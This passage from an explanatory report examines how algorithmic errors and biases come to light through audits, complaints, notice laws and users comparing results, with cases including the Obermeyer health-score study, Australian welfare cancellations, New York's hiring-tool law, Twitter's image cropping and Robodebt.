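Ali and colleagues point out that their audit's figures describe only the ads they ran, not job and housing ads in general. They measured only sex and race, so they would have missed a bias against disabled users, for example. The figures also do not show how many people missed out on a job or a flat, because some people who did not see an ad would have ignored it or found the vacancy elsewhere.

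*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether Facebook's job ads reach men and women differently only because Facebook shows jobs to the people most likely to qualify. The study compared ads for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. It still found a difference by sex on Facebook, which qualifications couldn't explain, but found none on LinkedIn.

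Facebook's early reforms restricted how advertisers could target ads but did not address skewed delivery. After journalists showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude ethnic groups from housing ads, Facebook banned the use of certain attributes for such ads. In a later legal settlement, it agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or sex. But the audit had found skewed delivery even without such targeting. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system that makes the people who see a housing ad more closely match the audience the advertiser chose. This system addresses delivery, and it helps people who will never know that they missed an ad.

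### A health score that patients cannot compare

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of one widely used software package, which predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

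Cost is a poor measure of need when people have unequal access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients typically have lower recorded costs because they are less likely to seek or receive care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

In a hypothetical example, two women have the same heart disease and diabetes. An algorithm predicts that one will cost $12,000 next year and the other $8,000, because the second lives far from a clinic and misses appointments. The care programme accepts anyone predicted to cost more than $10,000, so only the first woman gets a nurse to coordinate her care. A year later, the second woman has cost $8,000, so anyone who checks the prediction against her bills will find no error.

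*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that, for this reason, a conventional validity check would have found no fault in the program. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were, as well as with the cost of their care.

The second woman couldn't have made this comparison. She may never have seen her score, and even if she had, she would have needed to know another patient's score, medical history and race. She would also have needed to compare many such pairs of patients, because a single difference could be due to chance. Her doctor could see her score and knew how ill she was, but *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that clinicians may not have realised that a low score could reflect a history of too little treatment.

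Statistical tests on complaints wouldn't have helped much either, because a patient who isn't offered a place has little reason to complain about the selection.

According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the fault would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 more would go to Black patients. The 288 other patients who would lose their places had even less reason to report the error, because it favoured them.

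These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they might not apply elsewhere. The team developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. But five years after the audit, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed numerical method for routinely checking health models in use for bias.

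### Payments cancelled under a law that had changed

In Australia, 964 people lost their income support unlawfully between 2022 and 2024. They knew their payments had stopped, but they couldn't see that the official and the software had skipped a step the law required.

The Targeted Compliance Framework is a system of rules and software that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job interviews or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it, and a benefits agency, Services Australia, decides on financial penalties. Private companies called providers set most people's tasks and record their failures. Someone who fails repeatedly enters a "Penalty Zone". Anyone who fails a third time there without a reasonable excuse loses four weeks of income support and has to apply again.

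Until April 2022, the law required the payment to stop at this point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official had to consider in each case whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) counts 985 such decisions between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

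The fault went undetected for 17 months, until outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, and it didn't tell the Ombudsman until late November 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman doesn't credit any complaint with exposing the fault. Welfare groups had warned for years about the dangers of automating these decisions, and repeated the warning while Parliament was considering the new law, but they were not reporting that the software ignored that law. The Australian Council of Social Service complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024, but the possibly unlawful cancellations had already come to light by then (ACOSS, 2025).

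This wasn't because people were afraid to complain. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that people made 11,652 complaints about employment services between July 2022 and July 2024. About 94% were about providers, mostly for problems such as poor service, unprofessional behaviour and bullying. Some of the other complaints, or even some of these, may have mentioned an unlawful cancellation. DEWR's records didn't allow it to report reliably how complaints about providers had ended or how many provider decisions people had challenged.

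People in the Penalty Zone could also correct errors about their own lives. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported over roughly the same period and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person concerned. Common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do. A person would know that she had been ill on the day of her appointment, even if the official didn't. But she could hardly be expected to know that the wording had changed from "must" to "may", or that the official's computer did not allow the decision that followed from that change.

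Comparing their decisions wouldn't have helped people notice the fault, since all 985 had it. It might have shown them that the decisions disproportionately affected First Nations people, who made up 46% of those who lost their payments but only 16% of the people using the service. An analyst who saw complaints in those proportions would have had good reason to investigate and might then have found the legal problem, but the proportions alone wouldn't have revealed it.

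Internal checks also missed that the automatic cancellations were unlawful, although they found other faults. DEWR reports that its staff discovered software defects that had wrongly penalised 1,326 people, for example by keeping them in the Penalty Zone for too long. Those defects made the software deviate from DEWR's rules, whereas the cancellations followed rules that were themselves unlawful. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations did.

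The best chance to prevent the error came in April 2021, a year before the law changed. Services Australia saw a draft, asked what removing "must" would mean, and called it "critically important" to discuss this and its other questions. DEWR answered that it didn't intend to change any processes. Finding the error required looking at the law and the software together, but DEWR's policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment.

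DEWR's own review suggests that the missing step changed the outcome for most of the 964 people affected. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the law properly. By 1 December 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, or about two-thirds.

The framework may contain a larger fault of the same kind. The Ombudsman is also aware of concerns about cancellations under another section of the law, which apply to people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. In September 2025, the Guardian reported an analysis estimating that over 300,000 people had had their payments illegally cancelled. DEWR had paused these cancellations in September 2024. They resumed on 26 October 2026, and DEWR expects the remaining paused parts of the framework to follow in early 2027.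 In its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR promised to restart each part only when its secretary is satisfied that the decisions and the software comply with the law.

### Experiments on outrage, refusals and explanations

Even when people learn that an algorithm has treated someone unfairly, they may protest less than they would if a person had done it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which participants, including technology workers, read about sex discrimination in hiring. They were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less likely to find the company legally liable. The main reason was that they thought an algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive.

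If outrage depends on motive, it is a bad guide to which errors deserve attention, even if people's view of the motives is reasonable. People may complain less about a biased program than about a prejudiced manager, although the program can affect more of them. A company can use it in every branch, while the manager can turn down only the women who apply to him.

Refused applicants may react differently from onlookers. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies in which people received good or bad news about their own applications. Those who were accepted felt less positive about the company if an algorithm, rather than a human, had made the decision. This made much less difference to those who were refused. The researchers' explanation is that people like to take credit for success and can do so more easily when a human has judged them, but can blame a refusal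 on somebody else in either case.

The two findings are compatible. A woman rejected by an algorithm may be about as annoyed as one rejected by a manager, but other people may sympathize with her less. This would matter most for errors that come to light only when many people compare their experiences or when others campaign on their behalf.

Neither finding shows that people complain less about algorithms. Bigman and colleagues told their participants about the discrimination, so nobody had to notice it, and answering a questionnaire takes far less effort than complaining. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, many people who blamed their insurer for a refusal never challenged it. A more direct test would randomly vary whether real refusal letters name a person or a program as the decision-maker, and then count the appeals.

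Explaining an AI system's decision can make it look right even when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to solve problems, such as questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. When the system explained its advice, people were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Someone who has just lost her income because of an AI decision has more reason to be suspicious than these participants, who were only using the system for advice. But she usually has less information than they did, because she can't work through the problem herself.

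The Australian cancellation letters show how little an explanation may reveal. They stated only that the person had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman rightly wants them to give proper reasons, which would help someone whose excuse an official had misunderstood. But a letter that accurately explained why the official had rejected her excuse would have described the whole of the test that applied before April 2022. The decision would have looked careful and lawful to a reader who didn't know that the law had changed.

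## Notice laws and the complaints they produce

Lawmakers often respond to harms that people can't see by requiring organisations to give the people affected more information. A *notice* tells a person that a decision was made, that a machine took part, or why the decision came out as it did. These types of information help with different kinds of complaint.

Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because it recorded her income as $14,000 instead of $41,000. A notice of use, such as "we assess applications with automated tools", tells her that software took part but not that it made a mistake. A notice of the decision tells her that the bank refused her. A notice of reasons might add that her income was too low. That should make her suspicious, but she could also conclude that the bank is strict. If the letter gives the figure of $14,000, she will see the error at once.

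Some recent American laws focus on telling people that AI is used rather than explaining individual decisions. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as promotion, but the state has postponed its rules on what the notices must contain. Connecticut's new law requires employers to disclose a tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to give the core reasons for a decision against someone, but legislators removed that requirement. A rejected applicant in Connecticut may therefore know which software assessed her but not why she was rejected.

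### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best-studied notice law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to send the notice at least ten business days before they use the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and let the candidate ask for another selection process. A candidate can write to ask what type of data the tool collects and where it comes from, and the employer has 30 days to answer. A rejected candidate does not learn from the notice or the answer what her score was or whether it was the reason for her rejection.

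The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an *impact ratio* of 35/50, or 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law relies on candidates to avoid employers with biased tools, and on complaints to catch employers who ignore the rules.

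The law is a weak source of complaints about employers that break it by not giving notice, because their candidates usually don't know that a tool was used.

Even a candidate who knows about the tool can't easily tell whether the law covers it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. An employer that officially gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight is exempt. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

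### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of what employers did in the law's first months, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and often found the search frustrating, because an audit could be in a website's footer, a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file. Ordinary applicants are unlikely to search that hard.

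Some of the 95% of employers may not have been breaking the law. They may not have used such a tool, or may have used it in an exempt way, and an employer may send its notice by email instead of posting it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. Job applicants can't find this out, though a regulator with the power to demand records could.

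Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but the employers that published them may not be typical, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Consumer Reports also mentions research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below 0.8. Candidates are therefore most likely to see figures for the tools they have least reason to complain about.

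### Two complaints in two years

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Cunningham and Witt report that the department received very few complaints about hiring tools in that period. A blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number at two.

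The auditors tested the complaint channel by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and trying to complain. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They add that staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that the department's website didn't explain how to make one.

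The bad helpline can't be the main reason so few complaints were recorded. If it lost three-quarters of real complaints, two recorded complaints would mean that about eight people tried to complain, in a city of more than eight million. The blog post reports only 12 test calls, so the true share of lost calls is uncertain, but even a 95% loss would mean only about 40 attempts. Most potential complaints must be lost earlier, when applicants don't notice a violation, don't know the law exists or see nothing to gain from complaining. They can't sue under the law, and a complaint about a missing audit won't get them a job.

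The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as whether a company's auditor was independent, what data was used and how the company posted its results. These violations are unconfirmed, and one company could account for several, but a gap that large suggests that the department's reviewers missed problems that a more careful reader would see. They had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

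All 32 companies in the review came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so all had made some effort to comply. The review left out employers that published nothing, which made up most of the sample in *Null Compliance*.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first claim has little weight, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence and its helpline turned away most of the test callers who offered some. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to record complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. Better call handling will help the few people who already want to complain, but the department declined to research why it gets so few complaints and refused to set up a process for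 finding violations that nobody has complained about.

### New York's enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. It has also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) attributes the statement to three city agencies.

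WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the examples of enforcement it gives concern other matters, such as delivery workers' pay. The department has more capacity to enforce the hiring law, but there is little sign yet that it is using that capacity to do so. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring and promotion tools affect employees.

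One of the pay cases may offer a better model for hiring than the hiring law. In September, DoorDash, a food delivery company, agreed to pay $131.5 million over claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. It also has to support a platform where workers can send information about their trips directly to the department, whose analysts will use it to look for violations. A worker can report what happened to her without knowing that the company broke a rule, because the analysts can compare her trip with thousands of others to work out whether it was lawful.

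Job applicants could do something similar by reporting where they applied, whether they got a notice and how long the rejection took. Hundreds of rejections within a minute of applying would suggest that a tool had made the decisions, even if each applicant assumed that a manager had read her application.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the specific reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. A lender that refuses someone because of a low score has to say what lowered the score, such as late payments or too much existing debt, and not just that the score was too low.

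A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets applicants check a lender's reasons against their credit report. If a lender used a credit report, it has to name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The same law covers landlords who turn people down because of a tenant screening report. Those reports can also contain errors, such as the other man's conviction in Chris Robinson's report.

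These notices are much better than New York's at revealing wrong facts, which the Federal Trade Commission found to be common in credit reports.

The notices are less useful when a decision applies a wrong rule to correct facts. If a lender refuses a wife like those in the Apple Card investigation because of her short credit history, the stated reason is accurate and she has nothing to dispute. She can't learn from the letter or her credit report whether women in her position are risky borrowers.

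### Removed posts in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has one of the most complete systems of notices and complaints. When an online platform removes a user's post or restricts her account, it generally has to send her a *statement of reasons*. The platform must give the facts and the law or platform rule behind the decision, say whether it used automation, and explain how she can challenge the decision. She then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide her complaint. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

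A user in this position can judge the decision unusually well. She wrote the post, so if the platform says it removed her photograph for nudity and the photograph shows an onion, she knows the platform is wrong. She may still disagree about whether a joke counts as harassment, but she has the same evidence as the reviewer.

The Act also lets someone who reports a post as illegal complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so the platform can learn about wrong approvals as well as wrong removals. Complaints can reveal a wrong approval only if somebody reported the post.

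Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Like American health insurers' appeal figures, these counts don't give an error rate, because users choose which decisions to contest.

The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. If a platform based these on a random sample of its removals, researchers could compare them with the complaints it receives and estimate the share of wrongly removed posts that their authors contest.

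### Two rights in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates the right to complain from the right to an explanation. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI products follow the rules. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't entitle the person who complains to a new decision. Complaints could help reveal systematic errors if the authority compares them.

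Article 86 is more useful to the individual. It applies to decisions based on many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But she has to ask, which requires knowing or suspecting that AI took part.

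The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. Amendments in 2026 then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to tell people that an organisation is using such a system to make decisions about them. People may therefore get a right to an explanation before organisations have to tell them that a system is being used. But Article 86 may have little force during the delay, because it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk.

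### When a notice leads to a useful complaint

These laws show what a person could put in her complaint, but comparing them can't show how many complaints a particular notice would produce, because they cover different decisions and people. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* describes one law in the table, which takes effect in California in July 2027. It applies when an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

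| Notice | When it arrives | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tool | At least ten business days before use | Published bias figures, if she finds them |
| US loan refusal | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | The reasons, against her own records and credit report |
| EU post removal | When the platform acts | The cited rule, against her own post |
| California dismissal | After the decision | The data about her that the tool used, if she asks for it |

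A notice sent before a decision can help people avoid a tool, but they can't yet know whether it will treat them wrongly. By the time an applicant is rejected, she may have applied for 30 other jobs and forgotten which employer sent which notice. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because its notification duties were too broad, and the new law drops most of the advance notices. Dropping them probably prevents few useful complaints, because an employee who has just lost her job has a specific decision to challenge and can ask to see the data behind it. But the law doesn't help applicants who were never hired.

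To detect bias, people need to know how the system treated others, and none of the notices sent to individuals shows this. New York's published audits come closest to showing it. If employers had to include the tool's impact ratios in rejection letters, a woman who saw a ratio of 0.7 for women would have grounds for a complaint that she couldn't have found in her own application. Many of the women who complained would have been rejected by a fair tool too, so the department would have more complaints to sort through, but it received only two in two years and could handle more.

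## Bias found collectively by ordinary users

People can also learn how a system treats others by comparing results among themselves, without a notice or a professional auditor. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) defines the practice in its title as users noticing harmful behaviour while using a system, then trying to understand and test it. The study describes four stages: someone notices something odd, usually by accident; they tell others; the group suggests explanations and tests them; and the operator may then change the system.

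In nine of the 15 cases Shen and colleagues list, the people who started the audit were researchers or worked in technology, rather than ordinary users. Shen and colleagues also found their cases through news and social media, so the list can't show how often such efforts fail.

### White faces in Twitter's previews

From 2018, Twitter used a program to crop large pictures into small previews. The program gave every part of a picture a *saliency score*, a prediction of how likely people were to look there, and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. It was trained on recordings of people's eye movements.

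In September 2020, researcher Colin Madland tweeted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague to show that the call software had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him.

Thousands of users joined in. One put a photo of Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at one end of a very tall picture and a photo of Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell, whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

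Swapping positions and ties was a sensible way to rule out other explanations for how that pair of photographs was cropped, but it couldn't show that the program generally favoured white people. Some tests suggested otherwise. The Next Web's *Why Twitter's image cropping algorithm appears to have white bias* includes one with Obama, Raphael Warnock, George W. Bush and Donald Trump in which the pattern didn't appear. Vinay Prabhu, a scientist, posted 92 pictures made from a database of standardised portraits, and Gizmodo reported that Twitter's program chose the Black face in 52 of them. That result is inconclusive too, since a fair coin gives at least 52 heads in 92 tosses about one time in eight.

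### What the measurements found

Twitter had tested the image-cropping program for bias before using it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), its staff combined faces from two groups, such as Black and white people, in 200 trials per pair of groups, and found no bias.

After the complaints, Twitter ran a much larger test. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes the test, which used 10,000 random pairings of celebrity photographs for each comparison. According to the company's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the program favoured white people over Black people by 54% to 46%. The gap was wider between white and Black women (57% to 43%) than between white and Black men (52% to 48%).

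The first test was too small to find a bias of this size. If the program chooses the white face 54% of the time, about four in five tests with 200 trials will miss the bias because their results could be due to chance.

Prabhu returned to the question with Whaley and Birhane in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, using the code that Twitter had by then released. They copied the tall format of the Obama and McConnell picture and tested 500 pairs of faces for each comparison. They found much larger differences than Twitter had. They also examined 336 red-carpet photographs of women, because some users had complained that the program cut off women's heads and showed their bodies.

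| Users' claim | Twitter's result | Prabhu and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| It favours white faces | White face chosen in 54% of pairs | White face chosen in 59% of pairs of men and 82% of pairs of women |
| It favours men | Woman chosen in 58% of pairs | Woman chosen in 54% of Black pairs and 70% of white pairs |
| It shows women's bodies instead of their heads | About 3% of crops missed the head, for women and men alike | 41% of the red-carpet photographs |

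The users were right about race, at least on average, but wrong that the program preferred men. Their third claim was true of one kind of photograph, those taken on the red carpet. Celebrities there stand in front of a wall of company logos, and the program often centred the crop on a logo near the woman's body. Yee and colleagues had seen the same thing with the numbers on sports shirts, but such crops were rare in their sample. So the users had found a real fault that barely showed up in a general sample, although they were probably wrong about its cause. Prabhu and colleagues tested only photographs of women, so their figure doesn't show whether men fared better. Google's and Apple's cropping programs almost never made this mistake with the same photographs, so Twitter could have avoided it.

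There may be no single correct figure for the racial bias. Prabhu and colleagues found that a small change in a picture's shape, lighting or background could change which group the program favoured. Yee and colleagues suspected that light skin stood out more against dark backgrounds, which would explain why the program had favoured Black people in Prabhu's first test, on a white background. But in his later test, which put white space between the faces, the program favoured white people. This result seems to weaken Yee and colleagues' explanation, which they had described as speculative.

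### How a small bias can look total

Many users thought Twitter's program nearly always chose the white face. A preference of 54% to 46% can easily create this impression. Suppose 1,000 users each test one pair of faces. About 540 see the program choose the white face, and 460 see it choose the Black face. If everyone in the first group posts the result and most people in the second group don't, readers will see hundreds of examples of bias and few counterexamples.

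The program's design made this worse. It always chose the point with the highest score, even if another point scored almost as high, so a tiny difference between two faces could decide the crop. Yee and colleagues call this *argmax bias*, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. The program also cropped the same picture the same way every time, so the Obama and McConnell preview remained a single observation even if millions of people saw it and thousands repeated the test.

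Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one example can prove from faults that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough, because this should never happen. Proving racial bias at Twitter required a comparison. Users can make such a comparison if they agree beforehand which pictures to test and then post every result, but few online crowds are that organised. In every case Shen and colleagues studied in depth, users struggled to keep track of what others had already found.

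### Why Twitter removed the crop

Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping in October 2020, when its own tests still showed no bias. In March 2021 it began showing some users whole photographs instead of cropped ones, and in May it extended this to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps. The change covered only photographs with standard proportions, so it would not have applied to the Obama and McConnell picture, which was over five times as tall as it was wide.

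Twitter's main argument for dropping the cropping program was that even one that treated every group equally would take away people's choice about how to present themselves, and that people are better at cropping their own pictures. The measured bias was secondary, so the users got most of what they wanted without having to prove their claim. It helped that Twitter could do without the program, whereas a lender facing a similar accusation would still have to decide who gets a loan.

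### Complaints that didn't spread

A user had complained about the same program 20 months earlier, in January 2019. The news site VentureBeat had tweeted a picture of two men and two women, all prominent AI researchers, and the preview cut off both women's heads but neither man's. Hardly anyone ran further tests, and Twitter didn't change the program. When somebody raised the issue again in September 2020, over a thousand people liked the tweet, but few joined the discussion.

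Shen and colleagues can't explain the difference. The people who started the two audits had similar numbers of followers. The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 may have made people more alert to racial bias, and the race test was easy to repeat with new faces. Neither reason relates to how serious the fault was.

Unproven complaints can also attract publicity. From about 2011, small businesses accused Yelp, a review site, of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums and attracted a lot of attention. Shen and colleagues write that the businesses filed almost 700 lawsuits, although the title of the article they cite refers to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The businesses lost in court for lack of evidence.

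Guests on Booking.com had much better evidence. They found that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, and anyone could confirm this by filling in the form. The site had no forum, so guests could only warn one another in their reviews, and the problem received little publicity. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1, perhaps because of these complaints, so a clear fault that is easy to fix may not need a campaign.

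Rare faults are the hardest for users to confirm collectively. If 20,000 people read a post about a fault that affects every user, all of them can check it for themselves. But if the fault affects one user in 10,000, only about two readers will be able to confirm it, and the rest may conclude that the author is mistaken. Dai and colleagues similarly note that the ChatGPT update OpenAI withdrew in 2025 affected people who used it for all kinds of purposes and produced funny or shocking screenshots, whereas many serious faults do neither.

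### What users know that testers don't

Users with the right background can spot errors that a development team would overlook. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning program. The team learned only after release that the program called mosques and synagogues "churches". In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. The English read normally, so a tester who didn't read Persian would have had no reason to suspect an error.

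*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes a series of behavioural studies by DeVos and colleagues of how users find problems that experts miss. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), these studies suggest that users' own experience of bias strongly influences how they search. This helps users find biases that experts haven't thought of, but a group with few users may have nobody looking for the biases that affect it.

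Lam and colleagues gave people without technical training tools for forming hypotheses and for collecting and presenting evidence. According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), these tools let the participants lead an investigation of a whole system. Dai and colleagues note that such research has found groups of shared problems, including new ones, but also real disagreement between users. If users disagree about whether a joke is offensive, for example, a simple vote will favour the larger group. Shen and colleagues' suggestion to let users vote for the reports that most deserve attention would have the same drawback.

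### Paying people to find bias

Some organisations have tried to make these searches more systematic through *bias bounties*, in which they pay outsiders for reports of bias, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found only five such programmes, all launched by American organisations between 2021 and 2024. They were short contests, and the published prize funds ranged from $7,000 to $24,000.

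In 2021, Twitter held the first bias bounty, a contest that rewards people for finding harms in an AI system. It covered the image-cropping program that Twitter had already partly retired. Entrants had one week and had to submit code that reproduced the harm. The winners included a doctoral student in computer science, a machine learning engineer and a company. The users who first reported the problem got no reward. The judges gave more points to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for bias against small groups, such as trans people. Such bias is also easily overlooked on social media.

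Trained testers can still find patterns that users are unlikely to see in the previews of their own pictures. In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő ran Twitter's program on photographs from homes with different incomes and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

Newer projects work with a particular community over a longer period. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes designing auditing tools with teachers in Hawaii. It warns that companies often recruit their user-auditors from online job platforms, which may not produce the best results. *MonitrLLM* presents a system that collects a community's everyday conversations with AI models and records what each user wanted and whether she thought she got it. Because the system records successes as well as failures, it avoids the problem of the 460 users who never post. But users judge the results themselves, so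 a person who receives a convincing wrong answer will probably count it as a success.

### Decisions that nobody can repeat

Twitter's users could test the system without understanding saliency scores, because they could see the result and upload another picture a minute later, for free and without risk. Most of the 15 cases involve systems that users can test this way, such as search engines and translation programs. Only one, the Apple Card complaints, concerns a decision on someone's application, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination in that case.

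Mary Louis could not have applied for the same flat 20 times, with a different income or credit history each time, to see how SafeRent's score changed. Tenants could compare their scores instead, but they would have to tell one another about their debts and evictions, and no two of them would differ in only one respect.

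## Public inquiries into Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

Government agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan each demanded money that people didn't owe, and continued for years despite many complaints. Each agency could look at the files of everyone it made decisions about, so it should have been good at telling a one-off mistake from a systematic error.

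Auditors, parliaments and a royal commission investigated these cases. Inquiries like these are useful for showing where complaints get stuck, because investigators can demand internal memos and question officials under oath. They can't show how often an agency receives a complaint, finds a fault and quietly fixes it, because they start from a known disaster.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

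Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, calculates unemployment benefit fortnight by fortnight, and claimants must declare their earnings for each one. The tax office records the total an employer paid someone over a year or a shorter period of employment. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two on a huge scale and demanded money back from people who seemed to have declared too little. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), if someone didn't reply to the department's letter or left gaps in her answer, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights of the job. This is called *income averaging*, and the scheme that relied on it became known as Robodebt.

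In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing for them. In each of the other 13, she gets no shifts and claims the full A$500. She receives A$6,500 in benefits over the year and is entitled to all of it.

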